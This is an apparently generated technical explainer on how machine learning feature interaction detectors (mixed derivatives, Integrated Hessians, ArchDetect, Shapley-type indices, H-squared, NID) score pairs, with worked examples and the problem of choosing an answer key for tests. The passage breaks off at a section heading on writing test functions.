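# Testing feature interaction detectors against known interactions, and why the detectors disagree

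## What a feature interaction is, and what a test can take as the truth

A machine learning model takes a set of inputs, called features, and returns an output. An insurer's model might take a car's age, its brand and its driver's age, and predict the number of claims. Two features interact when the effect of one on the output depends on the value of the other. *Beyond Interaction Scores* (Gao and Sun, 2026) describes an example from French motor insurance. New cars of one brand, recorded as B12, average 0.45 claims per year of cover. Older B12 cars average only 0.08, and new cars of the other brands average between 0.10 and 0.19. Gao and Sun trained a model on part of these records, and it predicts a claim rate for new B12 cars that is 2.3 times what the separate effects of car age and brand would give.

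A feature interaction detector scores how strongly the features in each pair, or each larger group, interact. Analysts use detectors to decide which joint terms a simple pricing formula needs, or to find out what an opaque model such as a neural network is doing. Detectors often rank the same model's pairs differently, so users need to know which detector to trust. The usual way to find out is to test them on a case where the true interactions are known.

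The idea of interaction comes from experimental statistics. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (Tsang, Enouen and Liu, 2021) traces it to the nineteenth-century field trials of John Lawes and Joseph Gilbert at Rothamsted, an English agricultural station, which used factorial designs covering all combinations of the factors under study. In the 1920s Ronald Fisher's analysis of variance turned the comparison into a formal test. These early researchers looked for interactions in measurements. From about 2000, researchers began to train an accurate prediction model first and then search the model for interactions. Since then, "interaction" can mean a property of the data or of the model, and this ambiguity causes much of the trouble with testing detectors.

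### Additivity and its failure

The definition that most of this literature uses appears in Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive Learning via Rule Ensembles*. A function F has no interaction between features xᵢ and xⱼ if it equals a sum of two functions, each of which leaves out one of them:

F(x) = g(all features except xᵢ) + h(all features except xⱼ)

If no such g and h exist, the two features interact. Sorokina, Caruana and colleagues (2008), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions with Additive Groves of Trees*, give the example sin(x₁ + x₂) + x₁x₃. Here x₁ interacts with both x₂ and x₃, but x₂ and x₃ do not interact with each other, because neither term contains both. They also stress that interaction has nothing to do with correlation. Whether features interact depends on how the output responds to them, regardless of which feature values occur together.

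Two small tables of outputs, which Gao and Sun use as their example, make the definition concrete. They differ in one cell.

| | Additive: x₂ = 0 | Additive: x₂ = 1 | Effect of x₂ | Changed: x₂ = 0 | Changed: x₂ = 1 | Effect of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 | 100 | 120 | 20 | 100 | 120 | 20 |
| x₁ = 2 | 90 | 110 | 20 | 90 | 110 | 20 |
| x₁ = 3 | 70 | 90 | 20 | 70 | **130** | 60 |

In the additive table, every output is 100, plus 0, −10 or −30 for the row, plus 0 or 20 for the column. The row effects do not lie on a straight line, but the table is still additive because additive effects don't have to be linear. Once the 90 becomes 130, no set of row and column effects can reproduce the table.

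A quick check for this is the finite difference, which uses only four outputs. It is the output with both features present, minus the output with only the first, minus the output with only the second, plus the output with neither. Here, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 count as "absent". If x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1 count as "present", the additive table gives 90 − 70 − 120 + 100 = 0, and the changed table gives 130 − 70 − 120 + 100 = 40. But if "present" means x₁ = 2 instead of 3, even the changed table gives 110 − 90 − 120 + 100 = 0, so a finite difference can miss an interaction if it uses the wrong cells.

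A feature's main effect is what it contributes on its own, whatever the values of the other features. In the additive table, the main effect of moving x₁ from 1 to 3 is −30. When features interact, the division between main effects and interactions is partly a matter of convention. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, point out that a modeller can move amounts freely between the two without changing any prediction. For example, the product x₁x₂ equals (x₁ − 1)(x₂ − 1) + x₁ + x₂ − 1. The short form has no main effects and the long form has two, yet they are the same function. The pair interacts under either convention, but the strength of the interaction depends on which convention is used.

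Larger groups work the same way. Three features have a three-way interaction if the function is not a sum of three functions that each leave out one of them. For example, x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₃ has three pairwise interactions but no three-way interaction. Another example from Sorokina and colleagues, x₁ raised to the power x₂ + x₃, has one. A three-way interaction requires all three pairs to interact. Testers rely on this when they break a large group into pairs for an answer key, but some of those pairs may interact only weakly.

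### One input or the whole model

A score can describe a single input (a local score) or the model as a whole (a global score). In *Can I Trust You More?*, Tsang, Sun and colleagues (2018) give the local example of a round yellow object in a picture, which is the sun or the moon depending on the sky around it. Their global example is the words "not" and "bad" in a review, which together almost always raise the predicted sentiment.

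Either kind of score needs two choices that the definition leaves open. The first is the baseline, the reference input or distribution of inputs that represents a feature being absent, such as a blank in place of a word or values from randomly drawn rows of the data. The second is the context, the values that all the other features keep while the detector tests a pair. Either choice can determine the result. For example, testing x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1 in the function x₁x₂x₃ gives a finite difference of x₃, so the pair shows no interaction in a context where x₃ is 0.

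Suppose now that x₃ is −1 in half of the data and +1 in the other half. The finite differences average to zero, while their squares average to one. Friedman and Popescu's condition averages the squares, so the pair interacts under it. Gao and Sun define an interaction on the model's average response to the two features, so under their definition the pair does not interact, as they note. The correct answer for this pair therefore depends on which of these two sensible definitions the test uses.

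### Interacting is different from contributing

A strong joint effect on the output does not show that two features interact. In the additive table, moving to x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1 together changes the output by −10, but the interaction is zero.

The two quantities can have opposite signs. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, discuss a film review that contains the words "bad" and "awful". To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a sentiment model gives 0 with neither word, −2 with either word alone and −3 with both. The joint contribution of the words is −3, as a reader would expect of two negative words. The finite difference is −3 + 2 + 2 + 0 = +1, because the second word lowers the score by only 1, whereas it would lower it by 2 alone. The positive result does not mean that the model treats "bad, awful" as praise. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu therefore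 use one formula to detect interactions and another to attribute a share of the prediction to them.

The size of an interaction does not reveal its logic either. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, compares two rules on a pair of features that are each "high" half of the time. One rule outputs 1 if either feature is high, and Oh evaluates it where both are. The other outputs 1 only if both are high, and Oh evaluates it where only the first is. With the average over the data as the baseline, the interaction is −0.25 in both cases. In the first case the features substitute for each other, and in the second the low feature stops the high one from having an effect. A test of detectors covers only which features interact and how strongly, so its answer key should not include the joint contribution or the mechanism.

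### Why testers construct their own cases

The true interactions in real data are unknown. For example, nobody knows the exact process that determines how often French drivers make claims, so nobody can check a list of interacting pairs against it. Expert opinion is a weak substitute. Gao and Sun cite two actuarial studies that each listed five interacting pairs for motor insurance, with only two pairs in common.

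A plausible explanation is limited evidence that a detected interaction is real. Sorokina and colleagues found an interaction between year and location in sightings of House Finches in the north-eastern United States, and explained it by an eye disease that was spreading slowly through the region. The explanation is persuasive, but it came after the detection, and a motivated expert could probably have explained a few false pairs too. Gao and Sun instead add the reported pairs to an additive model and check whether its predictions improve. This measures whether the pairs are useful, but a proxy pair, which seems to interact only because one of its features is correlated with a feature that really does, can also be useful.

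Hence the constructed function. For their test, Sorokina and colleagues took over one that Giles Hooker had used in 2004:

F(x) = π^(x₁x₂) · √(2x₃) − arcsin(x₄) + log(x₃ + x₅) − (x₉/x₁₀) · √(x₇/x₈) − x₂x₇

They generated 1,000 training points from it, trained ensembles of decision trees with and without a restriction against using a given pair jointly, and scored the pair by how much the restriction reduced accuracy. Before scoring the pairs, they dropped x₆, which the formula does not contain, and x₈, which had almost no influence on the output. Of the 28 remaining pairs, eight interact according to the formula. The method found six of these, one of them only barely, and reported no false pairs. It missed (x₃, x₅) and (x₇, x₁₀). Sorokina and colleagues attribute the misses to the narrow ranges of x₅ and x₁₀, which leave those interactions with hardly any effect on the data. Whether the misses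 count as mistakes therefore depends on whether one takes the truth to be the formula or its effect on the data.

### Three candidates for the truth

The easiest answer key to use is the written formula. Two features count as interacting if they share a term that does not split into a sum. This key doesn't account for the size of an interaction, and sometimes it doesn't account for the range of the inputs. Gao and Sun recomputed the strength of every pair that the usual key marks as true in ten widely used test functions. Of the 104 pairs, 40 had a strength below 2% of the function's standard deviation. Of those 40, 38 came from breaking a higher-order term into pairs. The other two pairs don't interact at all, because their terms are additive for inputs between 0 and 1. For example, the absolute value of x₁ + x₂ is an interaction if the inputs can have opposite signs, but for positive inputs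 it is just x₁ + x₂. A detector that correctly ranks such a pair last gets a lower score under this key.

That suggests a different key, the generating function restricted to the inputs that actually occur. The difference matters most when features are correlated. Let the formula be x₁x₂, and let x₂ equal x₁ in every row of the data. The product then equals x₁ squared, and a model can predict the output perfectly from x₁ alone, with no interaction. Here are three models that agree on every row such data could ever contain, with their finite differences for the input (2, 2) and a baseline of zero:

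| Model | f(2, 2) | f(2, 0) | f(0, 2) | f(0, 0) | Finite difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| x₁² | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (x₁² + x₂²)/2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The disagreement comes entirely from two inputs that never occur, (2, 0) and (0, 2). The pair interacts in the written formula, but no interaction is needed to fit the inputs that do occur. A model trained on these data may learn any of the three, because all three have the same training error.

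Friedman and Popescu describe a more ordinary case than perfect equality. If one feature has a curved effect of its own, a model can approximate the curve equally well through interactions with correlated features, so even a very accurate model can contain substantial interactions that the true function lacks. They call these interactions spurious and prefer that they not be reported. A gap in the data can also produce spurious interactions. Sorokina and colleagues generated data from x₁³ + x₂³, which is additive, and then deleted all points where both features were positive. Friedman and Popescu's own method gave an interaction strength of 0.0243 on the full data and 0.0824 on the remaining points. The exact ratio means little because this is a single pair of datasets, but the same additive formula generated both.

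The remaining candidate is the fitted model itself. Gao and Sun observe that a fitted model has some interaction on nearly every pair of features because it also fits noise, so the strict definition makes the model useless as an answer key. A tester therefore has to add a threshold or some other condition. Gao and Sun require that a second model, trained by the same algorithm on independent rows, learn the interaction again at a strength that matters. By that standard, a proxy pair can be a real interaction of the model even though it is false under the written formula.

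The right answer key depends on what the user wants to know. If they want to know what is in the world, the truth is the generating function on the inputs that occur, since nobody can learn more than that from data. The written formula also describes the world, but it covers what would happen if somebody set the features at will, in combinations that nobody has observed. If the user wants to know what the model does, the truth is the fitted model, including any interactions it learned from noise, because those still affect its predictions.

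Detector papers often consider both questions. Friedman's *Function Trees* (2024) offers one method for both understanding the system behind the data and explaining a model's predictions. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (2024) argues that methods that replace feature values without regard to the other features give no insight into the data, so it breaks down predictive power instead of the model's predictions. Oh thinks the choice depends on the purpose of the explanation, and runs every synthetic test twice. One run uses the true function in place of the model, so any error comes from the detector. The other uses a model trained on noisy samples, so the detector's errors mix with the model's.

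## How gradient, perturbation and decomposition methods score a pair

Most feature interaction detectors belong to one of three families. Gradient methods differentiate the model. Perturbation methods replace features with a baseline and compare the outputs. Decomposition methods split the model's output, or the network that computes it, into parts that belong to different features.

A small function is enough to show what each method computes:

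f(x) = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₁x₂ + x₃

Only x₁ and x₂ interact. The input to explain is (1, 1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0, 0). These are the outputs for every combination of present (1) and absent (0) features:

| | x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0 | x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 | x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 | x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₃ = 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| x₃ = 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 |

### Gradient methods

The slope of f in the direction of x₁ is 1 + 3x₂, so it depends on x₂. The mixed second derivative, ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂, measures how fast this slope changes as x₂ changes, and here it is 3. The slope in the direction of x₃ is 1 everywhere, so both pairs that contain x₃ score zero. This detector needs a differentiable model and one input, but no baseline. *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (Jumelet and Zuidema, 2023) squares the derivative, which gives 9. It also uses a version that multiplies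 the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives, by the input values, which gives 3 × 1 × 1 = 3.

In most models the mixed derivative varies between inputs, so a global score needs an average over data. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) describes a method by Cui and colleagues that aggregates the Hessian of a Bayesian neural network, which has probability distributions in place of fixed weights, over many inputs. As with finite differences, positive and negative values can cancel in a plain average, and averaging the squares avoids this.

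A derivative describes only the immediate neighbourhood of an input, and this can hide an interaction completely. Many networks use the ReLU activation function, max(0, z), which makes the whole network piecewise linear. Its second derivatives are then zero everywhere except at the kinks, where they don't exist. To see the effect, replace the product in the worked function with a ReLU:

g(x) = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3·max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) + x₃

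This function has the same eight outputs as f. But near (1, 1, 1) it equals 4x₁ + 5x₂ + x₃ − 3, which is additive, so the mixed derivative there is 0.

Smooth networks can have a similar problem. Janizek and colleagues describe a network that returns a high output when exactly one of two features is on. Its output is flat around all four inputs that occur, so the Hessian is zero at each of them, even though the function is almost pure interaction.

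Their own method, Integrated Hessians, therefore looks at the whole path from the baseline to the input. It builds on Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues developed to score single features:

φᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ [at x′ + α(x − x′)] dα

Here x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 to 1 along a straight line from x′ to the input. In the worked function, the slope for x₁ at position α is 1 + 3α, which averages 2.5. The same calculation gives 3.5 for x₂ and 1 for x₃. The three scores add up to 7, which is the function's output at the input minus its output at the baseline.

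For a general input, the score of x₁ is x₁ + 1.5x₁x₂, which is again a differentiable function. Integrated Hessians applies Integrated Gradients to this new function, and the share that goes to x₂ is the interaction score. For two different features, the formula is:

Γᵢⱼ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′)(xⱼ − xⱼ′) × ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ [at x′ + αβ(x − x′)] dα dβ

The mixed derivative of the worked function is 3 everywhere, and α and β each average one half, so the score is 3 × ½ × ½ = 0.75. Starting from x₂ instead of x₁ gives the same number. The full matrix is:

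| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 2.5 |
| x₂ | 0.75 | 2.75 | 0 | 3.5 |
| x₃ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each row adds up to the feature's Integrated Gradients score, and the whole matrix adds up to 7. The interaction term 3x₁x₂ contributes 3 of those 7, but the two cells for the pair hold only 1.5. The other 1.5 is on the diagonal, in the self terms of x₁ and x₂. Janizek and colleagues interpret a self term as the feature's main effect after its interactions are removed. By that reading, x₁ would have a main effect of 1.75, although its coefficient is 1.

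Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, call this leakage. When the method explains the score of x₁, x₁ itself moves along the path, so it receives half of the 1.5x₁x₂ in that score. In their example, x₁ + x₁x₂², Integrated Hessians puts 4/9 of the interaction into the two pair cells and 5/9 into the self terms. Most of the leaked amount goes to x₂, which has no effect on its own in this function.

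Leakage makes the size of a pair's score depend on the form of the interaction. The pair cells contain half of x₁x₂ but only 4/9 of x₁x₂². Leakage does not create false pairs, because a pair that doesn't interact has a mixed derivative of zero along the entire path. Baniecki and colleagues avoid leakage by keeping x₁ present while they measure how other features change x₁'s score. For the worked function, their method gives x₁ a self term of 1, and the interaction appears as 1.5 in each direction.

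In practice, a computer replaces the integrals with a sum over points on the path. Janizek and colleagues needed fewer than 300 points for every problem they tried, and often about 50. They timed Integrated Hessians on 1,000 inputs to a five-layer network. It was slower than its competitors with few features but became more practical as the number of features grew towards 500, because a graphics processor can compute the second derivatives for all pairs in parallel. The Hessian still takes a lot of computation for large inputs, a prohibitive amount according to Baniecki and colleagues.

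To handle ReLU networks, Janizek and colleagues replace each ReLU with SoftPlus, the smooth curve log(1 + e^(sz))/s, without retraining the network. A larger s brings the curve closer to ReLU but makes it bend more sharply, so the sum needs more points. For a one-layer network, their upper bound on the number of points grows with the square of s. Applied to g with a very large s, Integrated Hessians gives about 0.52 per cell instead of 0.75. The two functions agree on all eight combinations in the table, but the path also passes through inputs such as (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), where they differ.

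The result also depends on the baseline. If no single baseline is natural, Janizek and colleagues average the scores over many baselines drawn from the training data, a variant they call Expected Hessians.

### Removing features: ablation and finite differences

Perturbation methods need only the model's outputs, so they work just as well on decision trees or on a model behind a web service. The simplest one is group ablation, which removes both features and records the change in the output:

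f(both present) − f(both absent) = 7 − 1 = 6

The other features keep their values, so x₃ is 1 in both cases. The change of 6 is the sum of the main effects, 1 and 2, and the interaction, 3. Because its score includes main effects, group ablation is a poor detector of interactions as defined here. For example, removing x₂ and x₃ also changes the output by 6, from 7 to 1, although those two features do not interact. The method needs one model call per pair, plus one for the intact input.

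The finite difference fixes this with two more outputs. Removing x₁ alone lowers the output by 4, and removing x₂ alone lowers it by 5. These add up to 9, which is 3 more than the joint drop of 6, because each separate removal also destroys the interaction. In the usual order of terms:

f(both) − f(x₁ only) − f(x₂ only) + f(neither) = 7 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 3

For very small changes in the features, the finite difference divided by the sizes of the changes approximates the mixed derivative. For large changes, as Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu explain, the finite difference tests whether a flat plane can pass through all four outputs. The finite difference is also 3 for g, because it uses only outputs that f and g share.

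Each of these methods also needs a rule for removing a feature, and Jumelet and Zuidema distinguish three. Replacing the feature with a fixed baseline takes little compute but can produce inputs unlike the training data. The tester can instead draw replacement values from the data without regard to the remaining features, or draw values that fit those features. The choice changes the score. If absent features take independent random values of 0 or 1, the average outputs are 7, 4.5, 5 and 3.25, and the finite difference is 7 − 4.5 − 5 + 3.25 = 0.75. The model and the input are the same, but each removed feature is now absent only half the time.

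### ArchDetect and its two contexts

The worked function gives a finite difference of 3 whether x₃ is present or absent, but for other functions the result depends on which other features are present. A thorough detector would average over every combination of the other features being present or absent. For a pair among 40 features, that means 2³⁸ combinations, or about 275 billion.

ArchDetect, the detector by Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, uses only two. In one, all other features keep their values from the input. In the other, they all take their baseline values. The score is the average of two squares:

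½ [Δ(others at input) / (hᵢhⱼ)]² + ½ [Δ(others at baseline) / (hᵢhⱼ)]²

Here Δ is the finite difference, and hᵢ is the distance between feature i's input and baseline values. In the worked function, both distances are 1 and both differences are 3, so the score is ½ × 9 + ½ × 9 = 9. Because of the squares, ArchDetect gives the strength of an interaction but not its direction.

The method reuses many outputs across pairs, so it needs far fewer than eight calls per pair. It can score all 780 pairs of forty features with 1,642 model calls. Using so few calls relies on the assumption, stated by Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, that no interaction of more than three features requires some of them to be present and others absent. The function x₁x₂x₃(1 − x₄) breaks this assumption. At the input (1, 1, 1, 1), x₁ and x₂ interact only if x₃ is present and x₄ is absent. Neither of ArchDetect's contexts meets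 that condition, so it gives this pair a score of 0. The assumption seems reasonable when a blank replaces a word, but less obviously so for a table of measurements, where the baseline value can be as meaningful as any other.

ArchDetect can also report larger groups by merging overlapping pairs. If it detects (x₁, x₂) and (x₂, x₃), it returns the group of all three. This covers any three-way interaction, because all the pairs within one must interact, but it also merges pairs that only share a feature.

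### Deep Feature Interaction Maps

Another way to save model calls is to combine perturbation with gradients. *Discovering epistatic feature interactions from neural network models of regulatory DNA sequences* (Greenside, Shimko and colleagues, 2018) does this with Deep Feature Interaction Maps. The method changes one feature, the source, and measures how much this changes the importance of another feature, the target.

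Importance can come from any fast attribution method. Greenside and colleagues used gradient times input and DeepLIFT, which compares a network's activations with those for a reference input. With gradient times input, the importance of x₂ in the worked function is x₂(2 + 3x₁). This is 5 at the input and 2 after x₁ drops to 0, so the interaction score is 3.

Swapping source and target also gives 3 here, but the two scores can differ. For x₁x₂² at (1, 1), removing x₁ lowers the importance of x₂ by 2, while removing x₂ lowers the importance of x₁ by 1. A test with an unordered list of true pairs therefore needs a rule for combining the two scores, such as taking the larger one or the average.

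A single backward pass through the network gives the importance of every target, so the method needs one pass for the original input and one for each changed version. The number of passes therefore grows with the number of features, not the number of pairs. In DNA, each position has three possible substitutions, and Greenside and colleagues keep the largest of the three scores. A sequence of 200 letters takes 601 passes, whereas testing every combination of two substitutions would require about 179,000 double mutants. The method suits features with few possible values; for a continuous measurement, someone has to decide which changes to try.

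### Shapley-type indices

The Shapley interaction, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap indices average the finite difference over all contexts instead of using only one or two. They come from cooperative game theory, with features as the players in a team and the model's output as the team's payoff. A player's Shapley value is the average gain in payoff from adding that player to the team.

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, give formulas for all three indices. For a pair among d features, in a context where t of the other features are present, the weights are:

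- Shapley interaction index: t!(d − t − 2)! / (d − 1)!
- Shapley-Taylor index: 2·t!(d − t − 1)! / d!
- Faith-Shap: 6·(t + 1)!(d − t − 1)! / (d + 1)!

The last two formulas apply when the index covers single features and pairs but no larger groups. In each case the weights over all contexts add up to 1. Since the finite difference in the worked function is 3 in both contexts, all three indices give 3. With four features, the total weight on contexts of each size is:

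| Index | No other feature present | One other present | Both others present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Faith-Shap | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Shapley-Taylor thus depends most on the model's outputs near the baseline. The indices can score a pair differently when its interaction depends on another feature.

They also treat single features differently. In the worked function, the Shapley interaction index gives single features their ordinary Shapley values of 2.5, 3.5 and 1. These add up to 7, the model's output, so including the pair's score of 3 brings the total to 10. Shapley-Taylor scores a single feature by its effect when added alone to the baseline, which gives 1, 2 and 1, and the total with the pair is 7. Faith-Shap gives the same four scores, using a weighted regression to find the single-feature and pair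 scores that best reproduce the model's output for every subset of present features. The fit is exact here because the function has no interactions among more than two features.

Some matrices split the pair's score equally between two cells. Baniecki and colleagues show that each feature's Shapley value includes half of the pair's score, so x₁ gets 1 + 1.5 = 2.5. For the same interaction, a tester would see 1.5 in each cell of such a matrix and 0.75 in one from Integrated Hessians.

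Calculating the indices exactly requires the model's output for every subset of features. That is 65,536 outputs for 16 features, and the number doubles with each added feature. The software package *shapiq* (Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues, 2024) calculates the indices exactly for small problems and estimates them from samples for larger ones. It also includes a faster algorithm for models made of decision trees. Sampling can still be too slow. When Janizek and colleagues tried to estimate the Shapley interaction index with 200 samples for a network with 500 features, they put the running time for 1,000 inputs at about 1,000 hours.

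### Functional ANOVA and interaction energy

Functional ANOVA extends Fisher's analysis of variance from tables of measurements to functions. It splits a function into a sum of a constant, a main effect for each feature, a term for each pair, and so on. Each term must average to zero over each of its features, which makes the split unique.

The average depends on how the features are distributed. Suppose that all three features of the worked function are independent and take the values 0 and 1 with equal probability. The product then splits as follows:

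3x₁x₂ = 0.75 + 1.5(x₁ − ½) + 1.5(x₂ − ½) + 3(x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½)

Only the last term is the interaction. At (1, 1) it equals 0.75, the same as the finite difference with randomly drawn replacements. The rest of the product goes to the constant and the main effects, which follows from treating a feature's main effect as its average effect.

For a real model nobody has a formula to rearrange, so analysts estimate the terms from predictions. The usual tool is partial dependence. An analyst sets the two features to chosen values in every row of the data, leaves the other features alone, and averages the predictions. For the worked function, x₃ contributes 0.5 on average, which gives this surface:

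| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 4 |
| Column mean | 1 | 4.5 | 2.75 |

Subtracting from each cell its row and column means, then adding back the overall mean, removes the main effects. The bottom right cell becomes 6.5 − 4 − 4.5 + 2.75 = 0.75. The top left is also 0.75, and the other two are −0.75. Interaction energy is the mean of the squared remainders, 0.75² = 0.5625, and Gao and Sun rank pairs by it.

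H-squared, the older statistic by Friedman and Popescu, divides nearly the same quantity by the variance of the whole surface:

H² = Σ [F₁₂(x₁, x₂) − F₁(x₁) − F₂(x₂)]² / Σ F₁₂(x₁, x₂)²

F₁₂ is the partial dependence on both features, F₁ and F₂ are the partial dependences on each, and all three are shifted to a mean of zero. The sums run over the rows of the data. In the worked function, the main effect of x₁ moves the surface up or down by 1.25, the main effect of x₂ by 1.75, and the interaction by 0.75. The variance of the surface is the sum of their squares, 1.5625 + 3.0625 + 0.5625 = 5.1875. H² is 0.5625 / 5.1875, or about 0.11, which means that interaction accounts for about 11% of the variance in the pair's joint effect.

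That percentage measures the balance between interaction and main effects, not how much the interaction matters to the model. Friedman and Popescu point this out and suggest that users who want only influential interactions divide by the variance of the whole model, which gives 0.5625 / 5.4375 = 0.10 here. *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models* (2021) drops the denominator and takes the square root, which gives 0.75 in the units of the output. This matches the 0.75 from Integrated Hessians only because of the chosen inputs. If x₁ and x₂ came from independent standard normal distributions, the square root would be 3, while Integrated Hessians at (1, 1, 1) would still give 0.75.

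H² has no agreed threshold for a strong interaction. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) describes it as standardized between 0 and 1, but *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024) warns that it can exceed 1. When features are independent, H² stays between 0 and 1 because the interaction is one part of the surface's variance. When they are correlated, the parts no longer add up to the total variance, so H² can exceed 1. A more basic problem with correlated features is that setting two of them to chosen values in every row creates combinations that never occur, so the average depends on how the model extrapolates.

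Most of the computation in these methods goes into making predictions. Friedman and Popescu evaluate the surface at every row and average over every row, so 1,000 rows require a million predictions for each pair. A smaller sample is faster but makes the estimate less stable. Gao and Sun use a grid of 12 values per feature and average over 3,000 rows, which takes 432,000 predictions per pair. With 50 features there are 1,225 pairs, so ranking them all takes about 529 million predictions. Gao and Sun's whole procedure, including a test on a further model, runs in about four minutes on one graphics processor.

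### Looking inside the network

Contextual decomposition splits a network's activations rather than its output function. Murdoch and colleagues introduced it for LSTMs, networks that read a text one word at a time, and Singh and colleagues extended it to feedforward and convolutional networks. At every layer, the method divides each unit's value into a part from a chosen group of features and a remainder, then carries both forward to the output, where the group's part is its score. A pair's interaction is the score for both features together minus the scores for each alone.

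Biases, the constants in a network, make this difficult because they belong to no feature. In the function g, for example, the ReLU unit is max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), and the −1 is a bias. If the chosen group always takes the whole bias, each feature alone gives max(0, 1 − 1) = 0 and the pair gives max(0, 2 − 1) = 1, so the interaction is 3 after multiplying by the output weight of 3. If features instead share the bias in proportion to their contributions, each feature alone gives 0.5, the pair still gives 1, and the interaction is 0. Janizek and colleagues object that the way contextual decomposition splits the bias can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function.

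According to Jumelet and Zuidema, the method's existing extensions to interactions allow only adjacent features to interact, which is a problem when a sentence's subject and verb are far apart. The method also needs a separate pass through the network for each group of features. Janizek and colleagues knew of no straightforward way to apply it to the self-attention layers of a transformer, the architecture used in current language models.

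Neural Interaction Detection (NID) makes no predictions at all. Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions From Neural Network Weights*, start from the observation that two features can interact in a feedforward network only if their paths meet at some hidden unit. NID looks for such meetings in the first hidden layer, and scores a pair by a sum over the units of that layer:

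score(i, j) = Σ over units u of z(u) × min(|w(u, i)|, |w(u, j)|)

The weights w(u, i) and w(u, j) connect the two features to unit u. The factor z(u) measures how much the unit can affect the output, and is the product of the absolute values of the weight matrices above the first layer. The minimum makes sense because a unit cannot combine two features if either has a weight of zero, however large the other weight is. Tsang, Cheng and Liu chose the minimum over five other averages based on its results on ten synthetic functions, and then compared NID with other detectors on the same functions. This gives NID some advantage in that comparison.

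NID can score the same function differently depending on how a network represents it. One network can compute g with four hidden units, one for x₁ + x₂ − 1 with an output weight of 3 and one for each feature's separate effect. NID then gives (x₁, x₂) a score of 3 × min(1, 1) = 3 and the other pairs 0. A second network can merge the three separate effects into a single unit, max(0, x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃), with an output weight of 1. For inputs that are not negative, it computes the same function, but the merged unit adds min(1, 2) = 1 to the score of (x₁, x₂), raising it to 4, and gives each of the other two pairs a false score of 1.

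To address this, Tsang, Cheng and Liu penalize large weights during training, and in one version they add a small separate network for each feature so that main effects don't have to pass through shared units. NID can also make the opposite error, giving a score of zero to two features that interact strongly but enter separate units and meet only in the second hidden layer. Scoring takes negligible computation compared with training the network. With 40 features and 140 units in the first layer, scoring all pairs means computing about 109,000 minimums.

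### Scores in different units

The worked function has a single interaction with a coefficient of 3, and the methods give it scores from 0.11 to 9. All of these scores are correct, but they are in different units. To make the units clear, the table below also gives the scores after each of three changes to the function. In the second column of scores, the output is doubled. In the next, x₁ is recorded as 0 or 10 instead of 0 or 1, and the formula is adjusted so that all predictions stay the same. In the last, the coefficient of x₁'s own effect is raised from 1 to 10. The NID scores are for the four-unit version of the network.

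| Detector | Original | Output doubled | x₁ recorded as 0 or 10 | Main effect of x₁ raised to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed derivative | 3 | 6 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Integrated Hessians, per cell | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Group ablation | 6 | 12 | 6 | 15 |
| Finite difference and Shapley-type indices | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| ArchDetect | 9 | 36 | 0.09 | 9 |
| Deep Feature Interaction Maps | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
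| Interaction energy | 0.5625 | 2.25 | 0.5625 | 0.5625 |
| H-squared | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.015 |
| NID | 3 | 6 | 0.3 | 3 |

Doubling the output affects all pairs alike, so it doesn't matter in a test that uses only rankings. Changing a feature's unit of measurement or its main effect affects some pairs and not others, so it can alter the order. Scores from detectors such as the mixed derivative and NID depend on the features' units, so they are meaningful only after the tester has put all features on a common scale. Changes in main effects move group ablation and H-squared scores in opposite directions, even when the interaction stays the same.

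A pair's score also depends on the scale of the output. Suppose that two features each add 2 to a classifier's logit, the unbounded score that it converts into a probability, and that the logit is 0 without them. On the logit scale the features are additive. The probabilities are 0.50 with neither feature, 0.88 with either one and 0.98 with both, which gives a finite difference of −0.28. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu; Greenside and colleagues; and Gao and Sun all measure interactions in classifiers before the conversion to probabilities. A tester has to do the same for every detector in the comparison, and the answer key must use that scale too.

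## Writing test functions whose interactions are known

A test function is a formula whose interactions are known, so a detector's results can be checked against them. The tester draws random inputs, computes the outputs, and gives the detector either the formula itself or a model trained on the data. Each choice in the formula helps some detectors and hurts others, so the same detectors can rank differently on two reasonable test functions.

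### Choosing the terms

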